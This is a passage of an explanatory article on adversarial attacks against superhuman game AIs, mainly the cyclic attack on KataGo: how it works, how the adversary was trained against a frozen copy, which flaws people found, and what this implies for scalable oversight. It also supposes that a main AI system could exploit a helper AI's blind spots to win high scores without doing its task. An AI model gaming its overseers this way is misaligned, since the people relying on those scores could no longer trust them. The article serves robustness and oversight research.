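# What exploits of game-playing AIs imply for human oversight of superhuman systems

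## What happened in Go, and what does overseeing a superhuman system require?

An exploit of a game-playing AI is a repeatable way to make the system lose. People or programs find exploits by studying the system, and they need not be any good at the game. The best-known case concerns KataGo, a Go program that the computer scientist David Wu published in 2019 and that plays well above the strongest professionals. In 2022, researchers from MIT, UC Berkeley, McGill University and FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, trained a second AI system solely to beat KataGo. A human novice can beat this second system, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting far beyond human strength.

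One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, then studied its games, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Pelrine is a strong amateur, ranked one level below the top amateur ranking according to the Financial Times.

The result drew attention outside Go because people face the same question whenever they supervise an AI system that is better than they are at its task. They need to know whether they can still find out where it goes wrong and do anything about it.

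### The rules that matter

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players call a group "dead" if its owner can no longer save it, and they often leave dead stones on the board because capturing them would waste moves.

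The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the computer rules that Wang and colleagues used, each side scores one point for every intersection its stones occupy and every empty intersection in a region that only its stones border. White receives 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before scoring, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. Programs cannot do this, so an algorithm removes only the stones that are certain to die and counts all the others.

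The first exploit, the pass attack, depended on that difference. The adversary (the AI system trained to make KataGo fail) secured one corner, scattered a few stones across KataGo's much larger area and passed. KataGo passed in reply, which ended the game. KataGo's large area bordered stones of both colours, so it scored for neither side, and the adversary won on its corner. The researchers then added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary against the patched program. This adversary found the cyclic attack, which Pelrine learned.

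### How KataGo chooses a move, and in what sense it is superhuman

Wu describes KataGo's design in an edited interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a set of plausible next moves and an estimate of how likely each player is to win. A search procedure plays the suggested moves forward, runs the network on the resulting positions, and builds a tree of possible continuations. The network plays better with the search than alone. KataGo plays many games against itself this way, and the network trains on those games. As the network gets stronger, so does the search.

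The number of positions that the program examines before each move is its number of visits. At each branch where it is KataGo's own turn, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average of the network's estimates over the positions examined so far after move *c*, and P(c) is the probability that the network initially gave to that move. N is the number of positions already in the tree from the current one onwards, n(c) is the number of those that follow *c*, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that have a high initial probability but have been searched little. Because V(c) averages the network's estimates, more search corrects an error only when it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game. If the network misjudges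 a whole family of positions, the search can keep averaging wrong estimates for a very long time. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the adversary, each at KataGo's last chance to win. Even when allowed a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

There is little doubt about KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents. Programs overtook the best people in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one (Brueck, 2016, *Google AI Wins Final Go Match*), and KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo was. To compare KataGo with people, Wang and colleagues estimated its Elo rating, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost. They started with another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top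 30, and linked it to KataGo through a chain of matches between programs. They estimated that KataGo without search rates about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, and that it passes every human player beyond 128 visits of search per move. At 512 visits its rating was about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top-ranked person, which implies that KataGo would win about 98 games in 100.

These figures rest on the assumption that strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a second player will also beat anyone the second player beats. This is roughly true among ordinary players, but not for the adversary. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet a novice among the researchers beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues were looking for this pattern because it distinguishes an exploit from the less surprising discovery of a stronger Go player.

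Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on what the word means. In *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a July 2024 article in Scientific American, Wu said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR AI and one of the leaders of the research, said that his group had started to write "typically superhuman". Wu's wording is more useful because it clarifies what a rating measures. An Elo rating summarises results against opponents who are trying to play well, and it gives almost no information about the worst position an opponent could set up on purpose. From here on, "superhuman" means stronger than the best people in ordinary play, which is Wu's first sense.

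### The cyclic attack

The attack begins when the attacker builds a small group of stones inside an area where the victim is strong. The victim surrounds that group, and the surrounding stones link up into a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, so it has hostile stones on both sides. Finally, the attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring. Meanwhile, the attacker has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

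Wang and colleagues describe one such game, with the adversary as White and KataGo, using 1,600 visits, as Black. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small square group in one quarter of the board that would normally be judged dead. From move 74 it used those stones to help encircle KataGo's ring of stones, which took more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin until White's move 189, after which there was no escape. The saving moves were simple, and the researchers' Go expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found them. In games of this kind, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

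In the Go Magic interview, Wu explains that the usual rules of thumb for judging whether a group will live stop working when the group loops back on itself to form a ring. Such groups are rare in KataGo's training games, so the network applies what it has learned from ordinary groups and misjudges them. Wang and colleagues have direct evidence that the loop is responsible. They constructed pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other, but the best moves and the fate of every group were the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently.

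A person can state the idea behind the exploit in a few sentences and use it in games that look quite different, without memorising a sequence of moves. That is why Pelrine could learn it from a machine.

### What oversight would require

AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Supervision here means providing labels, reward signals or critiques that remain reliable after a model reaches human level, even when it knows things people do not or acts to mislead them.

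"Scalable oversight" earlier had a more modest meaning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites its use by Dario Amodei and co-authors in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. They also know of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The Go case is much more relevant to the shortage of skill that Bowman and colleagues have in mind than to the shortage of time.

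*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, points out that people by definition struggle to evaluate performance on tasks that need scalable oversight. It is therefore unclear how an overseer should respond when a system seems to be misbehaving, since the overseer may be wrong. A Go player who sees a strange move from KataGo has the same problem, but only for an hour or so, until the game ends and the score settles the question.

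Experiments on oversight need some substitute for that score. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with an AI model that knows more than they do but is unreliable, and experts grade the outcome only at the end. Their first trial used an answer key instead of experts. People who questioned a chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone, and up to 36 points above their own unaided scores. This suggests that people can get good answers from a model they have no reason to trust, though the trial had results from only eight participants and used questions whose answers were already known.

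Overseeing a system like KataGo involves four different jobs, and being able to do one of them is no guarantee of being able to do the next:

- Discovery is finding a flaw.
- Verification is confirming that the flaw is real, and that the observer has not simply misread a good move or seen a fluke.
- Reproduction is carrying the exploit out with understanding, so that a person can set it up afresh and knows roughly when it will work.
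- Correction is removing the flaw, or containing the damage where removal fails.

In Go, an AI adversary discovered the weakness in KataGo, and people could verify it mostly from the final score. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand. Wu and KataGo's other developers have only partly fixed the weakness.

### Two readings of the case

On the hopeful reading, the Go exploits show that people keep some leverage over systems that outclass them. KataGo is far stronger than Pelrine in ordinary play, but he could still beat it once he knew its weakness. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, FAR AI's own account of the work, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) write that a human can trip up even a superhuman system "if the human knows its weaknesses". If this holds in general, overseers need to learn a system's weak points, which may be simple enough for a person to grasp, but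 they don't need to match its ability.

The condition in that quotation matters, though, and the sceptical reading starts from it. Pelrine knew the weakness because a machine had found it, after a long search in which every game ended in a clear win or loss. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. On this view, the case shows what automated search can do when it has easy access to a fixed target and an unambiguous score, and humans contributed late in the process. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who spoke to Scientific American, comes close to this position. He granted that the results might "superficially" suggest a lasting human advantage, but he concluded that "we do not fully understand the AI systems we build today".

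FAR AI's researchers conclude from their result that a capable system need not be robust, and that deliberate attempts to break a system are essential before anyone relies on it where the stakes are high. They also describe a problem that makes the result less encouraging for overseers. Many proposals for supervising advanced AI give part of the job to a second "helper" AI, which scores the main system's behaviour. If the helper has blind spots like those that let Pelrine beat KataGo, the main system can earn high scores by exploiting them without doing the task.

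It is also unclear how far the case generalises. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit because it is superhuman by a wide margin and learned by playing against an opponent that was always trying to win. They chose it for that reason, which makes the attack's success stronger evidence that other systems are vulnerable. But Wang and colleagues also concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, in which case the result would not generalise far.

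The two readings differ most clearly on tasks without a final score. If people do keep leverage over stronger systems, they should be able to confirm and repair flaws in work that no simple rule can judge, even when a machine has to find the flaws for them. On the sceptical reading, they should do much worse on such tasks, because nothing would show which apparent flaws are real, either during the machine's search or when people read its results.

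## Who found the flaws in game-playing AIs, people or programs?

People have found flaws in game-playing AIs many times, mostly without a program built for the purpose. In two video games, players used tricks they had found themselves to beat programs that had beaten professionals. In Go, David Wu says somebody had noticed that programs misjudge ring-shaped groups a year or two before the adversary exploited the weakness. But nobody is known to have turned a flaw into a dependable way of beating a top Go program until a machine did it. The sceptical reading is therefore only partly right about the history. People do find flaws in systems stronger than they are, but most of the flaws they found on their own in the strongest Go programs were misjudged positions, which are of little use to a player who can't steer the game towards them.

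### The ring weakness before 2022

Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only after training the adversary that exploits it. They add that it was also not known that exploiting the weakness could win games consistently. Wu says the weakness itself was found earlier. Posting as "lightvector" in the thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* on the Go forum Life in 19x19, he wrote that the "cyclic group topology weakness was first found, in like 2020 or 2021". Around that time he tested other strong programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo, and all of them made the same misjudgements.

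In another thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, luigi quotes a second statement by Wu, who wrote that programs trained in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, were already known to misjudge "two-headed dragons" often. A two-headed dragon is a large group that loops around a living enemy group. It has no ordinary eyes, only two points that would normally be false eyes, meaning the owner would eventually have to fill them to keep the stones connected. Because the stones also connect the other way around the loop, both points become real eyes and the group lives. Wu described the adversary as just the first case of someone automating a bot to play for such positions.

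Wu doesn't name the person who noticed the problem or link to a report from the time, so the date depends on his memory. It is also unclear whether a player came across such a position in a game or a developer went looking for one.

Wu's account and that of Wang and colleagues are compatible, because someone can know that a program misjudges a position without knowing how to reach that position in a game. Wu could test Leela Zero by setting up a board by hand and reading the program's estimates. But a player who wants to win this way has to start from an empty board and steer an opponent that chooses its own moves into building the ring.

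Players ran into this difficulty as soon as the attack became public. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, someone posted diagrams that reduced the attack to surrounding KataGo's ring from inside and outside. Another player asked whether it was really that easy, and was told that forcing KataGo to make the ring "is another question". A third player captured a large group from KataGo but still lost, because the capture didn't make up for the points lost elsewhere. One player did soon win, against a version limited to 50 playouts (roughly, visits) per move. All these players had the adversary's games to learn from, which nobody had in 2021.

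Ordinary play would not have taught them much, because such positions are rare. In a discussion on the website LessWrong, Wu estimates that large rings not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He writes that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and is usually news when it does. Lin (2016) reviewed a professional game with a two-headed dragon for the European Go Federation and told readers that most of them would never see one in their own games. One contributor to the Online Go thread had used KataGo to review games since February 2020 and had never seen a situation like those under discussion.

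By the time the attack was public, Wu could also say fairly precisely what triggered the error. RobertJasiek objected that any claim about what a neural network had learned was guesswork about a black box. Wu agreed that his explanation was "not proven", but both his own tests and the paired positions of Wang and colleagues pointed to the closed ring as the trigger. In his tests, Wu edited positions and watched how KataGo's predictions of who would own each point changed. This took patience and a good knowledge of the program, but didn't require an adversary.

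### Errors that players noticed while using the programs

Wang and colleagues compiled an overview of known failures of Go programs, largely from discussions with Wu. The overview includes rings and describes several failures that predate their attack.

The best-known flaw concerns ladders, often the first tactic that a Go beginner learns. In a ladder, the defender has only one move that might escape, and the attacker has only one that keeps up the threat. The pattern repeats one step further along a diagonal, often for dozens of moves. It ends when the defender's stones reach the edge or enemy stones and are captured, or reach friendly stones and escape. The result can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. Programs misread ladders even when they examined thousands of positions per move, and Wu dealt with this in KataGo by adding a hand-written ladder calculation to the network's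 input.

Programs also occasionally failed to detect that a very large group was about to run out of liberties, in positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. KataGo receives liberty counts as an input, which reduces the problem. A third weakness was the Flying Dagger, an opening sequence named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. It is so complicated that a player who misses one unusual move falls behind. Wu added a large collection of variations to KataGo's training to address this.

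These repairs did not fix every flaw. *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (2021) describes a match against Leela Zero in which a KataGo network entered a losing ladder despite a high number of playouts. Its poster waited some months to see whether further training would remove the error, but it did not. An older network handled the same ladder without trouble, so the weakness may have arisen during later training.

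In a typical case from August 2021, the British amateur dhu163 was looking through a game that KataGo had played against itself and couldn't understand why Black had resigned (*a rare katago l&d issue*, 2021). Working by hand, dhu163 found that Black had just missed a move that would have killed White's largest group. KataGo still estimated that White was 30 to 50 points ahead until dhu163 played the variation out to the end, when the estimate swung to Black. The amateur was already fairly confident after checking the variations, but wrote that they would not have dared to post the claim without this reversal. Wu replied that more training should fix the error eventually, and sooner if he added starting positions from this game.

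According to a participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, Wu adds positions to KataGo's training when he identifies a blind spot. These positions usually come from professional games in which the human found a better move than KataGo's analysis did. Professional players thus helped correct a superhuman program, in most cases without intending to.

Few of these errors gave anyone a reliable way to win. Mirror Go, in which a player copies the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board, can work if the program never finds a good move that breaks the symmetry, but the program has most of the game to find one. Ladders may be an exception. A contributor to the Online Go thread mentioned "specialists" who could force Leela Zero into one, which would be a human-made exploit of a superhuman program, but gave no games or win rate. In the same LessWrong discussion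 as Wu, one of the researchers behind the Go attack said that, to the team's knowledge, theirs was the first exploit to consistently beat top programs that were using substantial search, without repeating specific sequences. The condition about repeated sequences excludes the cruder method of finding a game that the program lost and replaying its key moves.

### A position built by hand

Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, inspired the project to attack KataGo by devising a board position that it handled badly. Wang and colleagues print a hand-built position of this sort in their appendix. It is Black's turn, and Black has several separate columns of stones beside a large White group. If White plays between two columns, Black connects them at once; otherwise, Black connects any other two. Eventually all the columns join up and surround the White group, and Black captures it and wins.

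Most players could follow that plan once they had seen it. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses from this position 40% of the time. The researchers conjecture that the plan is difficult because it is long. Black has to answer every threat correctly over many moves, and one mistake loses the game.

The position is good evidence that a person can find a blind spot in a superhuman program by thinking about it. It is not an exploit in the sense used here, because it looks nothing like a real game and no opponent could steer KataGo into it. The researchers also tried several simple hand-written attacks that followed fixed rules. One of them, called Edge, won almost half its games as White against the unpatched program, which suggests that it depended on the same passing error as the pass attack. None of the attacks worked well once the researchers had barred KataGo from passing too early.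 Hand-written strategies therefore had some success against the easier flaw but almost no success against the harder one.

Programs also found other successful attacks on strong Go AIs. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and co-authors trained an attacker against a private replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 65% of games when the replica used 800 visits, a setting at which the replica was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a later "gift attack" on KataGo, also found by a trained adversary.

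People nevertheless decided where the programs searched. They had a reason to suspect KataGo, they chose the rules, and they blocked the pass attack, which led the next adversary to the ring. Commenters on LessWrong argued over who deserved credit for the wins that followed. One compared the adversary to computer preparation in chess, where a person who plays a computer's refutation of Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening has still beaten Carlsen. Another thought it much less clear whose win it would be if the refutation came from querying a simulated Carlsen millions of times. Separating discovery from reproduction removes most of the disagreement, because the two sides are crediting different steps.

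### Other games

Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo, in the fourth game of their 2016 match, is the most famous case of a person finding a flaw in a Go program. At move 78 he played a wedge in the centre, which AlphaGo had given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo replied badly and its position collapsed. Lee found the move under pressure during the game, after only three earlier games against this version. He had found a position that AlphaGo misjudged, but not a method for beating it again, and he lost the fifth game.

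Video games provide clearer examples of exploits found by people. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes an agent that outperformed professionals at a fighting game, using a single character and reacting much faster than a person. One player then found, without a program's help, a trick that takes almost no skill. When the player crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent would not attack and eventually fell off the other side.

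People also found flaws in OpenAI's bot for Dota 2, a strategy game usually played by teams of five. In August 2017 the bot beat several of the world's best players at a restricted one-on-one version. OpenAI then let others play against it, and within days they found repeatable ways to win, which *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes. One was to lure the computer-controlled soldiers, which normally march towards the enemy, into chasing the player around the map until the bot's tower fell. Another used an unusual choice of equipment to get an early kill.

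OpenAI's later five-player system was harder to beat. In April 2019 it defeated the reigning world champions, and OpenAI then opened it to the public for a few days. The system won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), but some teams found ways to win the few dozen others.

In January 2019, the Polish StarCraft II professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, won a live rematch against DeepMind's program AlphaStar, which had earlier beaten him 5–0. He repeatedly threatened its base with a small airborne force, and AlphaStar kept pulling its army back to respond. The version he beat was a new prototype that had trained for only seven days and had to move its view around the map as a person does. The win shows how quickly a professional can spot and exploit a flaw in a program's play, but this version had no record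 of superhuman play.

In two other cases, people set out to find weaknesses and had limited success. *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes two professional games testers who played against a fixed pair of DeepMind's agents in a version of Quake III, a shooting game. After 12 hours of practice, the testers won 25% of games. In January 2017, four leading poker professionals played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, and divided $200,000 in prize money according to their results. They compared notes and probed the program with unusual bet sizes, but lost heavily. *Superhuman AI for Heads-up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) explains that Libratus used those bets to find gaps in its own strategy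 and computed better responses overnight.

The table lists the main cases. A flaw is "reliable" if whoever knew it could win most games, or at least win repeatedly by the same method.

| Game | System | Superhuman? | Who found the flaw | How | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo, 2016 | Probably; beat Lee 4–1 | Lee Sedol | An unexpected move during play | No, one win |
| Go | Leela Zero and others: ladders | Yes | Players and developers | Noticing errors in games | Unclear |
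| Go | Several programs: rings, 2020–21 | Yes | Unknown; Wu confirmed it | Test positions | No known wins |
| Go | KataGo: missed kill, 2021 | Yes | dhu163 | Reviewing a game by hand | No, one position |
| Go | KataGo: separate columns | Yes | Researchers | Building a position by hand | No, unreachable in play |
| Go | KataGo without search: pass attack | No, about weak professional level | Trained adversary | Games against a fixed copy | Yes, 99.9% |
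| Go | KataGo with search: cyclic attack | Yes | Trained adversary | Games against a fixed copy | Yes, 97.3% |
| Go | AlphaZero replica, 800 visits | Possibly | Trained adversary | Games against a fixed copy | Yes, 65% |
| Super Smash Bros. | Firoiu and co-authors' agent | With one character | A player | Crouching at the edge | Apparently |
| Dota 2, one-on-one | OpenAI's bot, 2017 | Under restricted rules | Players | Unusual tactics | Yes, several methods |
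| Dota 2, teams | OpenAI Five, 2019 | Under restricted rules | A few public teams | Thousands of games | Rarely |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar prototype | Not shown | MaNa | Reacting during play | One win |
| Quake III | DeepMind's agents | Above strong players | Professional testers | 12 hours of practice | No, 25% |
| Poker | Libratus | Yes | Four professionals probed it | 20 days of play | No |

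The Smash Bros. and Dota 2 cases are the best evidence that people can find exploits without a machine. Both systems had outplayed professionals, and both had flaws that a player could trigger early in a game and see at once. The ring attack on KataGo, by contrast, needs long preparation with no sign of progress, so a person experimenting at random would almost never get far enough to learn that it worked.

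### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, a head start of roughly 18 points according to the Korea JoongAng Daily, and had spent months studying KataGo, according to The Korea Times (2026). Some analysts had thought a human might need as many as six stones, and many experts would have considered even one win a success.

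International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game after an error in a corner, when his estimated chance of winning had briefly passed 99%. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds.

Shin won by protecting his head start. In the second game he followed an opening sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. Later he cut a large White group in two and came out of the fight ahead. In the third game he concentrated on territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. This was very good Go, played with an advantage that Shin needed, rather than an exploit.

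Shin did think he had seen a weakness. He said KataGo was "too perfect", in that it doesn't take desperate risks even when behind. That helps a player who starts 18 points ahead, but not one who can't take the lead. Before the match he had called it "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game, and afterwards he would not claim he could beat KataGo consistently even with two stones.

Shin's result is weak evidence either way about whether KataGo was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. None of the three newspapers mentions the attack or a rule against it, and none identifies the version of KataGo that played. The attack may have been allowed but not tried. It may also no longer have been practical for a person, since KataGo had been training on ring positions since December 2022. That training had not made it immune a year later. FAR AI retrained an adversary that won 27% of its games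 against a December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, more than twice the 26,000 variations that KataGo could reportedly consider per move in Seoul.

Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start, while Pelrine, an amateur who knew about the ring, gave a KataGo-based bot a nine-stone head start and won. Months of study had improved Shin's play, but knowing about one specific flaw helped Pelrine far more.

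### How hard people looked

KataGo's first three years are weak evidence that people are bad at finding exploits. Many people used the program in that time, but mostly to practise and to review their games, whereas the adversary did nothing but try to break it. A player who wants to improve has little reason to spend weeks making strange moves in the hope that the program will break, and no known prize rewarded anyone for trying.

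The flaws that remained by 2022 were also unusually hard to find. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove easily discovered exploits, because the program encounters them and learns to counter them. Wu had removed others by hand after people noticed them, including the worst of the ladder and liberty errors. People therefore seem to have found few flaws in KataGo partly because ones they found earlier had been fixed. Similarly, people did well against the Smash Bros. agent and the first Dota 2 bot partly because they were among the first to play against them.

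Exploits found by programs are also better documented than those found by people. Researchers who train an adversary run a thousand games and publish a win rate, whereas the evidence for a trick found by a player is often a forum post and a diagram. The "specialists" who could force Leela Zero into ladders may have had a reliable exploit, but nobody seems to have measured how often it worked.

These biases make it hard to say how much people could find alone, but they don't imply that people find flaws as well as programs do. Wu knew about the ring weakness and had tested it in several programs, but is not known to have worked out how to win games with it. It took automated search to turn the known error into a winning method.

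A fair test would give skilled people what the adversary had: a fixed copy of the program, a clear score and months to do nothing but attack it. Nobody appears to have run that test on KataGo before 2022. The poker professionals had money at stake and 20 days, but Libratus changed overnight in response to their probing. The Quake III testers had a fixed target but only 12 hours.

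## How did the AI adversary find what years of human play had not?

The adversary found the ring weakness because it was trained only to beat KataGo, over about a million games, and could predict KataGo's replies while choosing its own moves. It was no better at Go than the people who had missed the weakness, and most amateurs can beat it.

### Playing against a frozen copy

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Wang and colleagues instead trained the adversary through what they call victim-play, in which it plays against a fixed copy of KataGo that doesn't learn from its losses.

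Freezing the opponent makes the problem much simpler, because a frozen opponent can't adapt to whatever beat it last time and becomes part of the environment. Game theorists call the strategy that does best against a particular opponent a best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, can look for a best response once the other player's strategy is fixed. Go has around 10^170 decision points, far too many to compute a best response exactly, so the result is an approximation.

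The adversary's neural network started with random weights. The researchers' rules required this, since they could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but could not see or copy its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access, called grey-box access. A random start also suited their purpose, because an adversary that began as a copy of KataGo might simply have become a slightly stronger Go player.

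Training otherwise follows much the same cycle as KataGo's own. As Wang and colleagues explain in a conference talk, the network and its tree search play games against KataGo, the network learns to imitate the moves the search chose, and the cycle repeats with a slightly stronger network. The network trains only on positions where it is the adversary's turn, because training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to play like KataGo rather than to beat it.

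A random network loses almost every game against a strong program, and those defeats give little information about which moves were better. To address this, the researchers kept a feature of KataGo's training in which the network also predicts details such as who will own each point at the end, so that it learns something about Go even from a lost game. They also used a curriculum, a series of gradually stronger opponents. KataGo's developers publish old versions of its network, and the adversary began against an early one that played without search. Once it was winning more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. After it reached the newest version, the curriculum gradually increased KataGo's search. The curriculum that led to the cyclic attack had 28 stages and ended with KataGo at 131,072 visits per move. For most of the later stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games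 before moving on.

### A search that predicts KataGo's replies

Ordinary tree search models the opponent as choosing the reply that is worst for the searcher. This makes sense against a strong player, but it would hide the cyclic attack, which works only if KataGo leaves its ring undefended for many moves. In the search, the modelled opponent would save the ring.

Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a variant called Adversarial Monte Carlo Tree Search, or A-MCTS. On the adversary's turns, the search picks a branch with the same kind of formula KataGo uses, but takes the estimates from the adversary's network. On KataGo's turns, the search runs KataGo's network on the position and draws a reply at random, according to the probabilities the network gives each move. The averages and counts in the formula leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there. The search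 therefore evaluates each plan against what KataGo is likely to do. If KataGo's network rarely answers a threat to its ring, the search rates the plan to capture the ring highly.

The basic version of A-MCTS models KataGo slightly inaccurately, because it predicts how KataGo would play without search, while the real KataGo often searches thousands of positions. A more accurate version reruns KataGo's entire search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. With the adversary at 600 visits and KataGo at 4,096, a single move could require about 2.5 million evaluations. The researchers trained the adversary with the basic version.

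That choice explains some of the adversary's defeats. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits. Pelrine found that in five of the nine, it had trapped the ring and was winning, but then made a mistake that let the ring escape. The researchers reran those five positions with the more faithful version, which found the right move in all of them once it simulated enough of KataGo's search. One position needed as many as 100,000 simulated visits, and two needed only 10.

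### The pass attack, the patch and the cyclic attack

Finding the pass attack took only 0.13% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. The adversary trained for about 92,000 games and 20.4 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 processor. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, but only 15% when KataGo examined eight positions per move, and none when KataGo examined 32. The attack also depends on computer scoring, so some Go players disputed that it exposed a real flaw.

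The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its remaining moves lay inside territory it was certain to keep. The patched program won all 1,000 test games against the pass adversary. FAR AI says the patch was meant to force the adversary to learn "a more interesting attack".

Gleave has recalled that during the second search, the team began to doubt whether the method could beat the patched KataGo and considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because their computing cluster had idle processors. A few days later the win rate rose sharply because the adversary had found a strategy that worked. When Gleave started the project, about half the people who gave him an opinion thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a vulnerability, while the rest thought that vulnerabilities obviously existed and that there was no point in demonstrating one.

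The finished cyclic adversary had trained for 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on one GPU. That is at most 14% of KataGo's training compute, because Wang and colleagues give only a minimum figure for KataGo. The table shows how often each adversary won. A dash means there is no comparable figure for that setting.

| KataGo's setting | Pass attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 99.9% | 100% |
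| 8 visits | 15% | – |
| 32 visits | About 0% | – |
| 4,096 visits | – | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | – | 82% |
| 10 million visits | – | 72% |
| Patched, no search | 0% | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | – | 95.7% |

The figures for one million and 10 million visits are rough because they come from only 50 games each, but they still show that extra search is not a practical defence. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and it still lost most of its games to an adversary that used 600 visits.

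The cyclic adversary needed 11 times as many training games as the pass adversary but 109 times as much compute. Most of the difference comes from the last stages of the curriculum, when KataGo was searching so much that each game took a lot of compute. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of KataGo's training compute, the adversary already won 65% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Finding the weakness therefore took much less compute than turning it into a nearly certain win.

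### From a rare accident to a routine

Wu estimates that large vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, which would largely explain why no one found the exploit by chance. If the rate were exactly 0.1%, someone who played 1,000 games against KataGo would see one such ring on average, and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. Even with a ring on the board, the player would need stones inside and outside it, and would have to keep attacking a group that KataGo rated as safe. The rest of the board would also have to be close enough for the capture to decide the game. Suppose, for illustration, that one ring in a hundred met these conditions. The player would then need about 100,000 games to see KataGo lose this way once.

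KataGo had far more opportunities to find the weakness. It had played about 56.6 million games against itself by the time the researchers attacked it, and at Wu's upper limit, 56,600 of those would have contained a vulnerable ring. But because KataGo was playing both sides, the side that could have attacked the ring also overestimated its safety, so self-play gave little incentive to attack it. In the comments on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu also suspects that the network counts liberties by a shortcut that fails only on large loops, so training put little pressure on it to learn anything more complicated.

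The adversary, by contrast, earned a reward whenever KataGo lost, however strange the game looked. At the natural rate, its roughly one million training games would have contained at most about 1,000 rings. By the end of training, the adversary was building them routinely. The team's Go expert examined ten games the adversary lost and found a ring, or a ring missing one stone, in every one.

The adversary did not have to hit on the whole strategy at once. The expert also sampled games from throughout the training and found a gradual development:

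- Early on, the adversary beat a weak version of KataGo by capturing groups that it had misjudged, but with no pattern that the expert could identify.
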